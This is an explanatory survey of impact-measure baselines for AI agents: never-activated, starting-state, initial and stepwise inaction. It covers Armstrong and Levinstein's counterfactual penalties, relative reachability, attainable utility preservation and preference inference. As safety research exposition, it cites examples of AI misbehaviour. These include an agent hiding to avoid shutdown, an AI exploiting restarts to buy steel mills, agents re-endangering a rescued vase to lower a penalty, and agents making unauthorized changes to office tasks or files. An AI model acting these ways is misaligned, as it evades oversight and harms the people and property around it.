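# Never-activated, starting-state and stepwise inaction baselines for measuring an AI agent's impact

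## Why measuring an agent's impact needs a baseline

An impact measure is a formula that penalizes an AI agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Researchers developed the main proposals between 2015 and 2020, mostly for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. To measure how much the agent has changed, the formula must compare the actual state with some other state or world, called the baseline. For a robot in a room, the baseline might be the room as the robot found it, or the room as it would look by now if nobody had ever switched the robot on. These can be quite different, since people and draughts move things whether or not a robot is there.

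### The vase and the omelette

The usual illustration of the problem comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because nothing else in the room affects the reward. The designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every possible side effect beforehand. An alternative is to penalize change in general. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, since the existing state of a place may already reflect what people want from it.

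Some changes are a necessary part of the task, though. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) pairs the vase example with one in which an agent's task is to make an omelette. Both agents break something irreversibly, but the box-carrying agent could have walked around the vase with only a short delay, while the other can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A good penalty should stop the agent from breaking the vase and still let it break the eggs. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna similarly defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that the agent's objective does not require.

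Current agents have the problem too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made changes that the user had not authorized in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files, and 42% of the reports involve harm outside the project the agent was working on. The office benchmark's designers could list the authorized changes for each task, but impact measures are for designers who cannot write such a list.

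### States, actions and doing nothing

Most of the proposals describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. A state fully describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the box is, and whether the vase is whole. At each time step the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent receives a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for picking actions.

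Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step until it arrives, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original size. The value of a state is the largest total discounted reward the agent can expect to collect from there.

The most important action for impact measures is the no-op, in which the agent does nothing for one time step while everything else in the environment carries on. In a toy environment, the programmer simply adds a no-op to the list of actions, but Krakovna conceded on AXRP that doing nothing is much harder to define in the real world.

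### The penalized reward

An impact measure usually enters the agent's goal as a subtraction:

r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, and s′ is the baseline. The deviation measure d converts the difference between s and s′ into a number, and β sets how heavily that number counts against the task reward.

A made-up example shows how one formula can protect the vase and still allow the omelette. Suppose the delivered box and the finished omelette are worth 10 points each, walking around the vase loses 1 point, and d is 1 for the broken vase and 1 for the broken eggs, with each penalty applied once. The robot earns 10 − β by going straight through the vase and 9 by going around it, so it takes the detour whenever β is above 1. The cook earns 10 − β with an omelette and 0 without, so it cooks whenever β is below 10. Any β between 1 and 10 therefore protects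 the vase and allows the omelette, without anyone telling the agent that eggs are different. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a flat rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would, by contrast, forbid the omelette however much anyone wanted it.

Other papers use the same subtraction with different letters. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) wrote U = u − μR, where u is for the task and R is for the penalty. They wanted an upper limit on u and none on R, so that success at the task could not outweigh the penalty for a large impact. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this form, with an agent that maximizes its outcome minus β times a rate of harm, where harm is measured against a reference action.

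### Two separate choices

The formula leaves open both the baseline state s′ and the deviation measure d, and a designer can choose them independently. Earlier work paired each baseline with a particular deviation measure. Some methods for safe exploration used the starting state as the baseline and measured how hard it would be to return to it. Armstrong and Levinstein used a world without the agent and measured how far a long list of quantities had moved. Krakovna and colleagues separated these pairs and combined them in new ways. This separation helps with diagnosis. When an agent behaves badly under an impact measure, the fault may lie in the baseline or in the deviation measure, and a designer can find out which by changing one and keeping the other.

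Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, also count the weight on the penalty as a separate design choice. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add the model the agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. Neither addition changes the distinction between s′ and d.

### How to measure the deviation

The simplest deviation measure is a distance between two lists of features. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined millions or billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The distance depends heavily on how the state is described. For example, Amodei and colleagues noted that a spinning fan counts as constant under one description and as constantly changing under another.

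Later proposals look at what the agent could still do. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps that the policy takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over chance. If the agent is already at y, the reachability is 1. If y is one certain step away, it is γ, and if the agent can never get there, it is 0. Without discounting, the quantity is simply the best available probability of ever arriving.

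One could then charge the agent 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. The trouble is that this number reaches its maximum as soon as the baseline is out of reach. An agent that has broken one vase pays no more for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which takes in every state:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

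S is the set of all |S| states. For each state x, the formula measures how much harder x is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline, and it averages these losses. (The 2018 paper sums the losses, while later authors average them, which only rescales β.) Two vases, each whole or broken, give four states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four out of reach and breaking the other puts a third out of reach, so the undiscounted penalty rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

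Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, put goals where relative reachability has states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), starts from a set of auxiliary goals, each with a reward function of its own, and penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue them. Spilled paint, for instance, sets back every goal that calls for a clean factory floor. As a comparison between two states, the measure is

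d_AU(s; s′) = (1/n) · Σ_i |V_i(s′) − V_i(s)|

where n is the number of auxiliary goals and V_i(s) is the value of state s for goal i. The full AUP penalty compares an action with a no-op and rescales the result. The auxiliary goals need not include the goal that the designer really had in mind. Turner and colleagues are betting that an agent which stays able to do many things will stay able to do the right one.

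If each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state, V_i is the reachability of that state, and the two formulas differ only in that one uses a max and the other an absolute value.

### A small example: losses only, or any change

Take an environment with four states. The vase is whole, or its shards lie on the floor, on the table or in the bin. The agent can smash the vase in one step, which leaves the shards on the floor, and from there it can move them to the table or the bin in one more. It cannot mend the vase. With γ = 0.9 the reachabilities are these:

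| State to reach | From "whole" | From "floor" | Change after smashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Floor | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Table | 0.81 | 0.9 | +0.09 |
| Bin | 0.81 | 0.9 | +0.09 |

Suppose that the vase is whole in the baseline and the agent smashes it. One state becomes unreachable, and the other three become slightly nearer. Relative reachability counts only the loss, so its penalty is 1/4 = 0.25. The attainable-utility measure, with reaching each of the four states as its auxiliary goals, counts both the loss and the gains, so its penalty is (1 + 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.09)/4 = 0.32. This case gives little reason to prefer one measure over the other.

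In the reverse case, the vase was about to fall, so the baseline is "floor", and the agent has caught it. Relative reachability penalizes only the small delay in reaching the three shard states, which gives (0.1 + 0.09 + 0.09)/4 = 0.07, or 0 without discounting. The attainable-utility measure still gives 0.32, because it uses the absolute difference and so penalizes a rescue as much as a breakage.

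Krakovna and colleagues regarded that symmetry as a defect. They argued that an irreversible effect should be penalized more than a reversible one, and that preventing a breakage is reversible because the agent can always break the vase later. Turner and colleagues chose the absolute difference to handle cases such as an agent that predicts it will be shut down if it does nothing, and hides in the factory instead. Hiding leaves the agent more able to pursue almost any goal than it would have been after the shutdown. The absolute difference penalizes that gain, whereas a penalty on losses alone would not. Both arguments have merit, and the choice affects later results about baselines, including whether an agent that has rescued a vase gains anything by smashing it afterwards.

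Neither rule distinguishes good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste the plant releases. The controller may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Weights on the states or goals can correct for this, but somebody has to supply them, and Krakovna said on AXRP that a useful measure free of human values is probably impossible.

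### Four baselines

We still need to specify s′. Let s_t be the actual state at time step t. In the notation for the inaction baselines, the number in brackets is the step at which the imagined inaction begins. Suppose a robot starts work in an office at step 0. The wind blows a window shut at step 3, the robot moves a chair at step 5, and it is now step 10.

| Baseline | Notation | What it is | In the office at step 10 |
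|---|---|---|---|
| Never-activated | none standard | The world as it would be if nobody had ever switched the agent on | Window shut, chair in its old place, nobody has had to step around a robot |
| Starting state | s₀ | The state at the moment the agent began to act | Window open, chair in its old place |
| Initial inaction | s_t^(0) | The state that would exist now if the agent had been present but had taken only no-ops since the start | Window shut, chair in its old place, an idle robot in the room |
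| Stepwise inaction | s_t^(t−1) | The state that would exist now if the agent had taken a no-op instead of its last action | Window shut, chair already moved |

The never-activated and initial inaction baselines are similar enough that Krakovna and colleagues used one name for both. They differ because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent's mere presence can influence its environment, and people may well behave differently around a machine they believe is running. Armstrong and Levinstein tried to reduce this difference by sealing the AI in a box, so that nobody outside could see whether it was active. Any visible impact would then come from its decisions rather than its existence.

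Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy, under which the system harms neither its environment nor itself. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues require only that it represent what happens by default, even if the default is bad, because its purpose is to filter out outcomes that the agent did not cause.

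A baseline can be judged by how it handles interference, offsetting and delayed effects. Interference is preventing changes that people or natural processes would otherwise have made, in order to lower the penalty. For example, a robot might take away someone's lunch so that the food stays uneaten. Offsetting is undoing the effects of one's own earlier actions to return to the baseline. This is desirable when a robot closes a door it had to open, but undesirable when it puts a rescued vase back in danger. A delayed effect appears some steps after the action that caused it, as when a vase dropped from a tall building breaks on reaching the ground.

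## Comparing with a world where the agent was never switched on

An AI that uses the never-activated baseline has to estimate, while it is running, what the world would be like without it. "Without it" is vague, because the designers might never have built the AI or might have built it and lost interest, and those worlds differ. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Stuart Armstrong proposed tying the AI's absence to a physical event. One AI writes the source code for another and sends it down a wire, where a random event occasionally erases it. The world without the second AI is then the world in which the erasure happened.

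In Armstrong and Levinstein's simpler version, the wire carries the AI's activation signal through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, and not-X is the event that the signal is blocked and the AI stays off. The AI estimates how likely various things are given X and given not-X, and its penalty R grows with the difference between the two sets of estimates.

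The AI's goal is then U = u − μR, where u is the capped score for the task. In the 2012 post, the cap is a thousand paper clips, so the AI gains nothing from making one more. Armstrong and Levinstein also want a score near the cap to be fairly easy to reach, presumably because an AI that struggled to reach it might take drastic measures.

X should be almost certain, but not quite. The probability of an outcome A given not-X is a ratio:

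P(A | not-X) = P(A and not-X) / P(not-X)

If X were certain, the denominator would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. But as long as the signal has some chance of failing, the size of that chance cancels out. Suppose the signal fails once in a million attempts, and the price of steel rises in 70% of those failures. Then P(A | not-X) is 0.70, just as it would be if the signal failed once in ten attempts. The designers can therefore make failure as rare as they like, so they can almost always use the AI.

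*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a related use of the idea, in which people ask an AI predictor how likely a future event is, assuming that the AI's own output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. If this assumption contradicts the predictor's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. Using a real wire that occasionally fails is one way to avoid this problem.

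### The box, and two meanings of "if"

Armstrong and Levinstein put the AI in a sealed box only to keep people from finding out whether X or not-X happened. They rely on the penalty to stop the AI from affecting the outside world, whereas other proposals rely on the box for that. A coherent message from the box would give away which happened, so they suggest putting a substitute inside, such as a chatbot or a human, to answer if the AI is off. The 2012 post's cruder idea for the same problem is to commit to running a million different low-impact AIs, so that no single run attracts much notice.

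"If the signal had failed" can mean either a conditional probability, which is what one should expect on learning that the signal failed, or a causal counterfactual, which is what would happen if someone intervened to stop it. The two differ when something else affects both the signal and the world. Suppose thunderstorms often interrupt the signal. Flooded cellars are then more likely given not-X, since a failed signal is evidence of a storm, and the AI would be penalized for dry cellars that it had nothing to do with. The causal version avoids this penalty because stopping the signal by hand carries no information about the weather. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the causal version in a footnote but use conditional probability for simplicity. This simplification matters little if the gas is truly random, because both versions then give the same answer.

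Reasoning about a world where the AI was never switched on gets harder once the AI has observed the effects of its own actions. In *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow*, Armstrong imagines a juror who hears a journalist blurt out that the defendant took part in a brawl. The judge tells the jury to reason as if this were false. If the juror does so but still takes into account what the journalist and the judge said, the best explanation may be a conspiracy against the defendant, and the juror acquits for a bad reason. Conditional and causal counterfactuals can both go wrong in this way. An AI with a year of memories would face the same problem if it tried to assume that it had never started. It can avoid this by using only background information from before it was switched on, as Armstrong and Levinstein do in one of their measures.

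### Measuring the difference between the two worlds

A complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running. Every fully described world therefore has a probability of zero, or very nearly zero, under either X or not-X, and comparing such worlds one by one is useless. Armstrong and Levinstein get around this by coarse-graining. They pick a very large number of variables and treat two worlds as the same if all the variables have the same values. If V stands for one complete set of values, the penalty is

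R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|

For example, one variable might be whether the price of steel rises this year. Suppose the probability of a rise given not-X is 0.70. An AI that makes paper clips in its own factory raises this to 0.71, so R = 0.01. An AI that tries to buy up the steel mills raises it to 0.99, so R = 0.29.

The variables need not be well defined. For example, a stock exchange's closing numbers can be defined as whatever signal comes out of a certain wire, even in worlds where the exchange has closed and the wire carries noise. The method relies on having so many different variables that the AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. The designers have to leave out variables tied too closely to X, such as the AI's own electricity use. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to whatever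 value it wanted, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

Taking the maximum can understate the AI's impact when there are many variables. Suppose a thousand sets of values are equally likely given not-X, and a thousand entirely different sets are equally likely given X. The AI has completely changed which sets of values are possible, but each probability has changed by only 0.001, so R is 0.001. Adding up the absolute differences, as Armstrong suggested in 2012, gives 2, the largest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein offered the maximum as one of several options, and the sum seems safer with many variables.

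Another of their measures concerns how important it is to know X. They take a large set of utility functions, each a different way of scoring the world, and a large set of facts. Then they look for the utility function and the collection of facts for which X makes the biggest difference:

R = max |E(u′ | facts and X) − E(u′ | facts and not-X)|

Here u′ is any of the utility functions and E is the expected score. If the AI has a low impact, knowing whether it started should change the expected score very little for any of these functions. AUP later used auxiliary goals in a similar way, but it measures how well the agent *could* do at each goal, while this formula measures how well the world is expected to do.

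The 2012 post has a variation in which the AI should leave the relative importance of other facts unchanged. In a normal year, the name of the next US president matters more than the fact that some pattern of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. For an AI planning to take over the world, the second fact would matter more.

Armstrong and Levinstein's third measure is undetectability. If no trace remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner trying to work out whether the AI was switched on, say, 50 years earlier. The reasoner might always succeed if it had all the evidence, so they give it a growing random sample and record ρ, the share of the evidence it needs before one answer is more than ten times as well supported as the other. If an AI had remade the planet, a tiny sample would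 be enough. A larger ρ therefore means a smaller impact, so the designer has to reverse the sign before using ρ as a penalty, a step Armstrong and Levinstein leave out.

All these measures count the success of the task as impact too. If the AI's job is to give stock market advice, good advice is itself a difference between the world where the AI is on and the world where it is off. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by comparing worlds with the same result. Suppose there are a thousand stocks and, if the AI is off, a random choice replaces its recommendation, with a one in a thousand chance of picking the best stock. The AI then compares the world in which it picked the best stock with the world in which the random choice did. The success itself adds no penalty, but anything else the AI did to bring it about still does. For this to be safe, Armstrong and Levinstein want success by luck not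 to be too improbable, because the AI's world only has to resemble the one in which the random choice succeeded.

### If people switch the AI on again

After a failed start, the obvious thing to do is to try again. Suppose people do this with probability 0.9, and the restarted AI behaves exactly as it would have the first time. For the AI that buys up steel mills, the probability of a price rise given not-X is no longer 0.70 but

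0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.961

R falls from 0.29 to 0.029 because the baseline now consists mostly of worlds with an active AI. This could change the AI's choice. Suppose μ is 10, buying the mills earns the full task score of 1, and the modest plan earns 0.5.

| | Own factory | Buying the mills |
|---|---|---|
| Task score u | 0.5 | 1 |
| R if people leave the AI off | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| U if people leave the AI off | 0.4 | −1.9 |
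| R if they retry with probability 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.029 |
| U if they retry with probability 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

With retries, the AI buys the mills. A designer who knew the retry probability could compensate by making μ ten times larger. But if people were certain to retry, R would be zero and no value of μ would help.

Armstrong and Levinstein concede in a footnote that people will probably try again, and that the failure of a nearly certain signal may also make them doubt their estimates. They don't go into detail but cite two of Armstrong's earlier posts. *Humans get different counterfactuals* adds a stage that the signal must pass before it reaches the gas, and this stage blocks it one time in a hundred. People can't tell which stage failed. If the gas fails once in a million attempts, the odds are about ten thousand to one that the failure was in the extra stage, so people treat it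 as ordinary bad luck. A one-in-a-hundred failure is also common enough to plan for, so they can commit beforehand to leaving the AI off if it happens. The AI's baseline is still the world where the gas fails, but the people in that world now calmly keep their commitment. If this cuts the retry probability to 0.05, R recovers to about 0.28. The commitment has to be sincere, however, and in one deployment out of a hundred people will have to give up on an AI that works.

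The other post, *Acausal trade barriers*, concerns two AIs that never meet but reason identically. One values paper clips and the other staples, and each can make either one item of its own kind or ten of the other's. Each expects the other to choose as it does, so both make ten for the other. Armstrong prevents this cooperation by subtracting from each AI's score whatever it would expect if it had never been switched on. The paper-clip AI would have received its ten paper clips anyway, so it now scores 0 for cooperating and 1 for making its own paper clip. Armstrong and Levinstein think a similar method could stop an AI from taking future restarts into account, but it would need real changes, because the amount to subtract is itself an expectation given not-X and so would include the restarted AI's work. One could instead define not-X as every attempt to switch the AI on failing for a year,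 but people would then suspect sabotage, and the baseline would itself be a strange world.

Another AI can have the same effect as a retry. The Arbital article *Low impact* describes two AIs that share a task, each ready to take over if the other does nothing. Each concludes that its own work makes almost no difference, but together they can have a huge impact. The article credits Armstrong with noticing this.

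### Never switched on, or present but idle

Later researchers mostly used an idle agent as the baseline. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) mention Armstrong and Levinstein's definition but choose a policy of constant no-ops. They assume that a no-op has the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. Naiff and Goel treat the never-activated world as a form of initial inaction. In a gridworld, an idle agent rarely differs in effect from one that was never activated, because nobody there reacts to the agent's presence.

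The initial inaction and never-activated baselines can give different results in a hospital. Suppose a ward gets a robot that watches for falls at night, and the nurses, seeing it in the corridor, stop making hourly rounds. The robot does nothing, and a patient falls at one in the morning. The chance that someone finds the patient within an hour would have been 0.95 without the robot, but is 0.20 with an idle one. The robot receives no penalty under the initial inaction baseline, because the idle robot in that baseline also leads the nurses to stop their rounds. Under the never-activated baseline, R is 0.75, and the robot can reduce it only by doing something, such as calling a nurse. Putting the robot in a box would not help, since it has to be visible to do its job.

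This seems to favour the never-activated baseline, at least if the designer wants to know how the robot has affected the ward. But it also means the robot can be penalised for its mere presence, even when it does nothing. That may be unwelcome, because it gives the robot a reason to interfere with the people relying on it.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models an agent that does nothing separately from an agent that was never deployed. Each action has its own table of transition probabilities, and another table describes the environment without an agent. In the paper's gridworld example, the agent can choose to "stay", while the no-agent table includes people who go on improving things. With the numbers chosen for the example, the no-agent future has a value of about 7.8. About 4.1 of this comes from the good state people have already reached,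 and 3.7 from the improvements they are still expected to make. Marklund and colleagues use this value to judge the agent rather than to penalize it, and an agent that scores below it has done harm.

### Breakfast, elections and the weather

A small difference between two worlds can grow until they have little in common. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast has an enormous effect compared with a world in which the AI never ran. Intuitively, though, this shouldn't count as high impact, because many other trivial things could have swung the result.

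They reply that the AI should count only effects it could have predicted. If it can't tell how the voter will react to apricots, the probability that Alice wins is about the same given X and not-X, so breakfast adds no penalty. The 2012 post adds that the AI must estimate the two probabilities separately before subtracting them. Suppose a hurricane will strike one of a hundred places, each equally likely, and running the AI disturbs the weather enough that the location is chosen again at random. Each place has a probability of 0.01 with or without the AI, so the difference is zero everywhere. But if the AI simulated one future with itself and one without, the hurricane would strike different places in the two simulations 99 times out of 100. Lindner and colleagues recommended comparing probabilities for this reason. As of 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that did so, since existing ones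 compared the agent's path with a single baseline path.

Comparing probabilities weakens an objection raised by a commenter on the 2012 post. The commenter predicted that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects and force the world back onto its old path. If the baseline is a probability distribution, there is no single path to return to, and the AI is not penalized for unpredictable effects, though the objection still applies to effects the AI can foresee.

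The *Low impact* article also raises the concern that an AI penalized only for foreseeable effects might release a poison because it can't tell who will be hurt. Well-chosen variables should cover this case, because the AI can foresee that hospital admissions will rise even if it doesn't know who will fall ill.

Trivial effects that the AI can predict are harder to deal with. Lindner and colleagues point out that a better predictor sees more of the consequences of its actions. If an AI can work out that apricots will raise Alice's chances from 0.50 to 0.99, breakfast has an R of 0.49, more than buying up the steel mills. Coarse variables don't necessarily help, because election results and storms are coarse variables too. An advanced AI might also start describing the world in finer detail than its designers chose. If ordinary actions such as moving around have effects like these, a heavily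 weighted penalty will keep the AI from doing anything. A lower weight lets the AI work again, but it may no longer prevent serious harm, because the penalty doesn't distinguish serious harm from a change in the weather. In an extreme case from Naiff and Goel, an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by the mass moved, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison.

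Armstrong and Levinstein had already seen part of this problem. News that the AI did anything at all might affect economic policy or the future development of AI, and then no setting of μ may both allow useful work and prevent harm. They considered starting with a μ so high that the AI does nothing and lowering it gradually, but the designers might take a million steps without seeing any change and then jump past the safe range on the next one.

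Comparing probabilities works well for chaotic effects that the AI can't predict. Someone still has to decide which of the predictable effects matter, as with any baseline that compares acting with not acting.

### The case for the never-activated baseline

An advantage of this baseline is that nobody needs to define a no-op. If a program that dispatches trains sends no instructions, the trains may stop between stations, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as doing nothing. In the world where nobody switched the program on, human dispatchers are still at their desks, and that world is fairly easy to describe.

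This comparison also covers everything the agent has done since it started, including the work of any other agents it has built. Suppose an AI that manages a reservoir releases slightly too much water every day. No single release matters much, but by August the releases together have raised the chance of a shortage from 0.02 to 0.60. Comparing this with the world where the AI was never switched on gives a difference of 0.58, however many small steps the AI took to get there.

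The agent's actions also don't change this baseline. After the AI drains the reservoir, its next action is still compared with a world where it hadn't, so that action doesn't look harmless just because the reservoir is already empty. This gives the agent a reason to undo its own work, including work that people wanted. But before designers switch an AI on, their alternative is to leave it off, and this is the only one of the four baselines that describes what would happen if they did.

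## Comparing with the state in which the agent started

The starting-state baseline needs only a record of s₀, a state that actually occurred, whereas the never-activated baseline requires an AI to estimate what would have happened if it had never been activated, which nobody can observe. A robot can record most of its starting-state baseline by photographing the room when it arrives, and its owner can check the photograph.

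The starting-state baseline doesn't require a model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. To compute the inaction baselines in their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues had to give the agent a perfect model of what would follow from each no-op. The starting state also stays the same, so a given state receives the same penalty at step 500 as at step 5. The initial inaction baseline depends on how many steps have passed, as Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), points out in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*.

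This baseline also gives the agent no reason to destroy anything that was intact at the start. Suppose a vase is moving towards the end of a conveyor belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. An agent compared with the world in which nobody intervened may gain by putting the vase back on the belt, because the vase would be broken in that world. In s₀, however, the vase is whole. When Krakovna and colleagues ran this experiment, agents with the starting-state baseline took the vase off the belt and did not put it back, under every deviation measure tested.

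### Leaving things as the agent found them

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed an early version of this idea to stop a software agent from deleting irreplaceable files when told to free up disk space. They used two kinds of rule, both of which compare the world with its state when the command was given. Under a "dont-disturb" rule, a condition that held at the start must still hold after every step. Under a "restore" rule, it only has to hold again at the end. A dont-disturb rule takes priority over the user's command, which takes priority over a restore rule. The agent will therefore refuse to delete the only copy of a protected file, but it may decompress a file and leave it that way if it can't do the job otherwise.

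Neither rule requires the agent to fix what was already wrong. If a supposedly private file was readable at the start, the agent can leave it readable. An agent that changes nothing therefore satisfies all the rules, so they can't contradict one another.

A penalty can also depend on the end result alone. Naiff and Goel describe a version that charges the agent at each step for the change in its distance from the baseline:

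γ · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}) − d(s_t; s′_t)

When these penalties are discounted and added up, the intermediate distances cancel. The first distance is zero because s₀ is the baseline, so the total is γ^T · d(s_T; s₀), where T is the last step. A robot that moves a chair out of its way and later puts it back receives no net penalty, whereas an ordinary penalty would apply at every step while the chair was out of place.

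### Keeping a way back

Research on safe exploration used the starting state for a different reason. A robot that learns by trial and error has to try unfamiliar actions, and most exploration methods assumed that it could eventually recover from any mistake, which isn't true of a helicopter that crashes. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore required that, whenever someone recalls the robot, it has at least a probability δ of returning to its starting state.

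Suppose that at the moment of recall the robot has a 90% chance of being somewhere with a certain way home, and a 10% chance of being somewhere with only an even chance of return. Its overall probability of getting back is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

This plan is acceptable if δ is 0.9 but not if it is 0.98. The robot also needs a single return plan that works well enough across all the maps it considers possible, because it may know that a way back exists without knowing which way it is.

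Finding the best plan under this condition is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently. From each place, their program first finds the return plan most likely to succeed, with a deduction for uncertainty about the terrain. It then finds the plan that explores the most while keeping the average chance of return above δ.

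They tested this on a simulated rover exploring a two-square-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter a crater easily and then be unable to leave. Without a safety requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater, and its uncertainty about the terrain fell by only 3,214 units of entropy. The reduction was 7,680 with δ at 0.98 and 35,975 with δ at 0.70. Both safety requirements helped the rover explore, but the stricter one helped less.

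The requirement protects the rover more than its surroundings, because the starting-state baseline protects only what the description of the state includes. In this simulation, a state is a position on a fixed map, so a rover that crushed something and then drove home would satisfy the requirement.

### How a reset policy works

A robot learning a task often needs someone to put everything back between attempts. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained simulated robots to do this themselves. Each robot learns a forward policy, which attempts the task, and a reset policy, which earns reward for returning to the kind of state in which attempts begin. They work together as follows:

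1. The forward policy proposes an action.
2. Before the robot takes it, the program estimates how well the reset policy could recover afterwards. If a successful reset is worth 1 and a failure 0, this estimate is the probability of getting back.
3. If the estimate is below a threshold, Q_min, the robot does not take the action and the reset policy takes over. Otherwise the robot acts, and the forward policy learns from the result.
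4. At the end of the attempt, the reset policy tries to return to the start and learns from its own success or failure.
5. If the reset policy keeps failing for a set number of attempts, a person resets everything by hand.

Suppose a robot arm pushes a puck around a table, with Q_min set to 0.4. The arm would avoid a hard push that left a 0.2 chance of recovering the puck, but it would make a gentle push that left a 0.7 chance. As the reset policy improves, the arm can try pushes that it previously had to avoid.

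In a small gridworld, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing the agent down. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned as much reward. The estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained several estimators at once. A cautious designer can stop the robot when any one estimate falls below Q_min.

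In the walking and running tasks, the reset reward was large when the robot stood upright, so a robot standing upright among broken vases would have counted as reset. Resetting also undoes the task itself. This is useful in training, because the robot needs to practise again, but once the robot is at work, people want the box to stay where it was delivered.

### Why the starting state might be worth preserving

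People have usually been living or working in a room before the agent starts there. They have put things where they want them and avoided breaking what they value, so the starting state has a merit that a random arrangement would lack. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) treats the starting state as evidence about what people want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have probably been avoiding it on purpose, and the robot should too.

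Suppose a vase stands on a busy route. If the residents don't care about it, there is a 90% chance that someone has broken it by now, but if they do care, there is a 5% chance. The vase is then 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 times as likely to be intact if they care.

Shah and colleagues' method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), applies this reasoning to a whole environment. It finds the preferences that make s₀ most likely, given the ways a person, Alice, could have acted before the robot arrived. It assumes that Alice usually, but not always, acts on her preferences. The robot then maximizes a weighted sum of these inferred preferences and its task reward.

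They compared RLSP with an agent that simply pays a penalty for any difference from the features of s₀. These were the results in five gridworld tests, when RLSP knew where Alice had started:

| Test | Penalty for leaving s₀ | RLSP |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Fails | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples, with no reward for doing so | Fails | Succeeds |
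| Replace the train's battery, with no reward for doing so | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that was never near Alice's route | Succeeds | Fails |

The penalized agent breaks the train immediately, to stop it moving away from its starting position. RLSP puts no weight on the train's position, because no preference about it helps to explain s₀. It also infers from a missing battery and a working train that Alice wants the train to keep running. The starting state can therefore be evidence for changing something.

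The last test shows a weakness of inferring preferences from behaviour. Alice never had occasion to break the distant vase, so its survival is no evidence of what she wants. RLSP did avoid the vase when Alice's starting position was unknown, because the routes it considered then included some that passed the vase. Shah and colleagues give oxygen as a more serious case. People want it in the atmosphere, but their actions didn't put it there, so RLSP would not infer that they want it. A plain penalty for leaving s₀ would protect both the vase and the oxygen, provided that the state description included them. RLSP also requires a model of how the environment works, and in these tests it used features that the researchers had chosen by hand.

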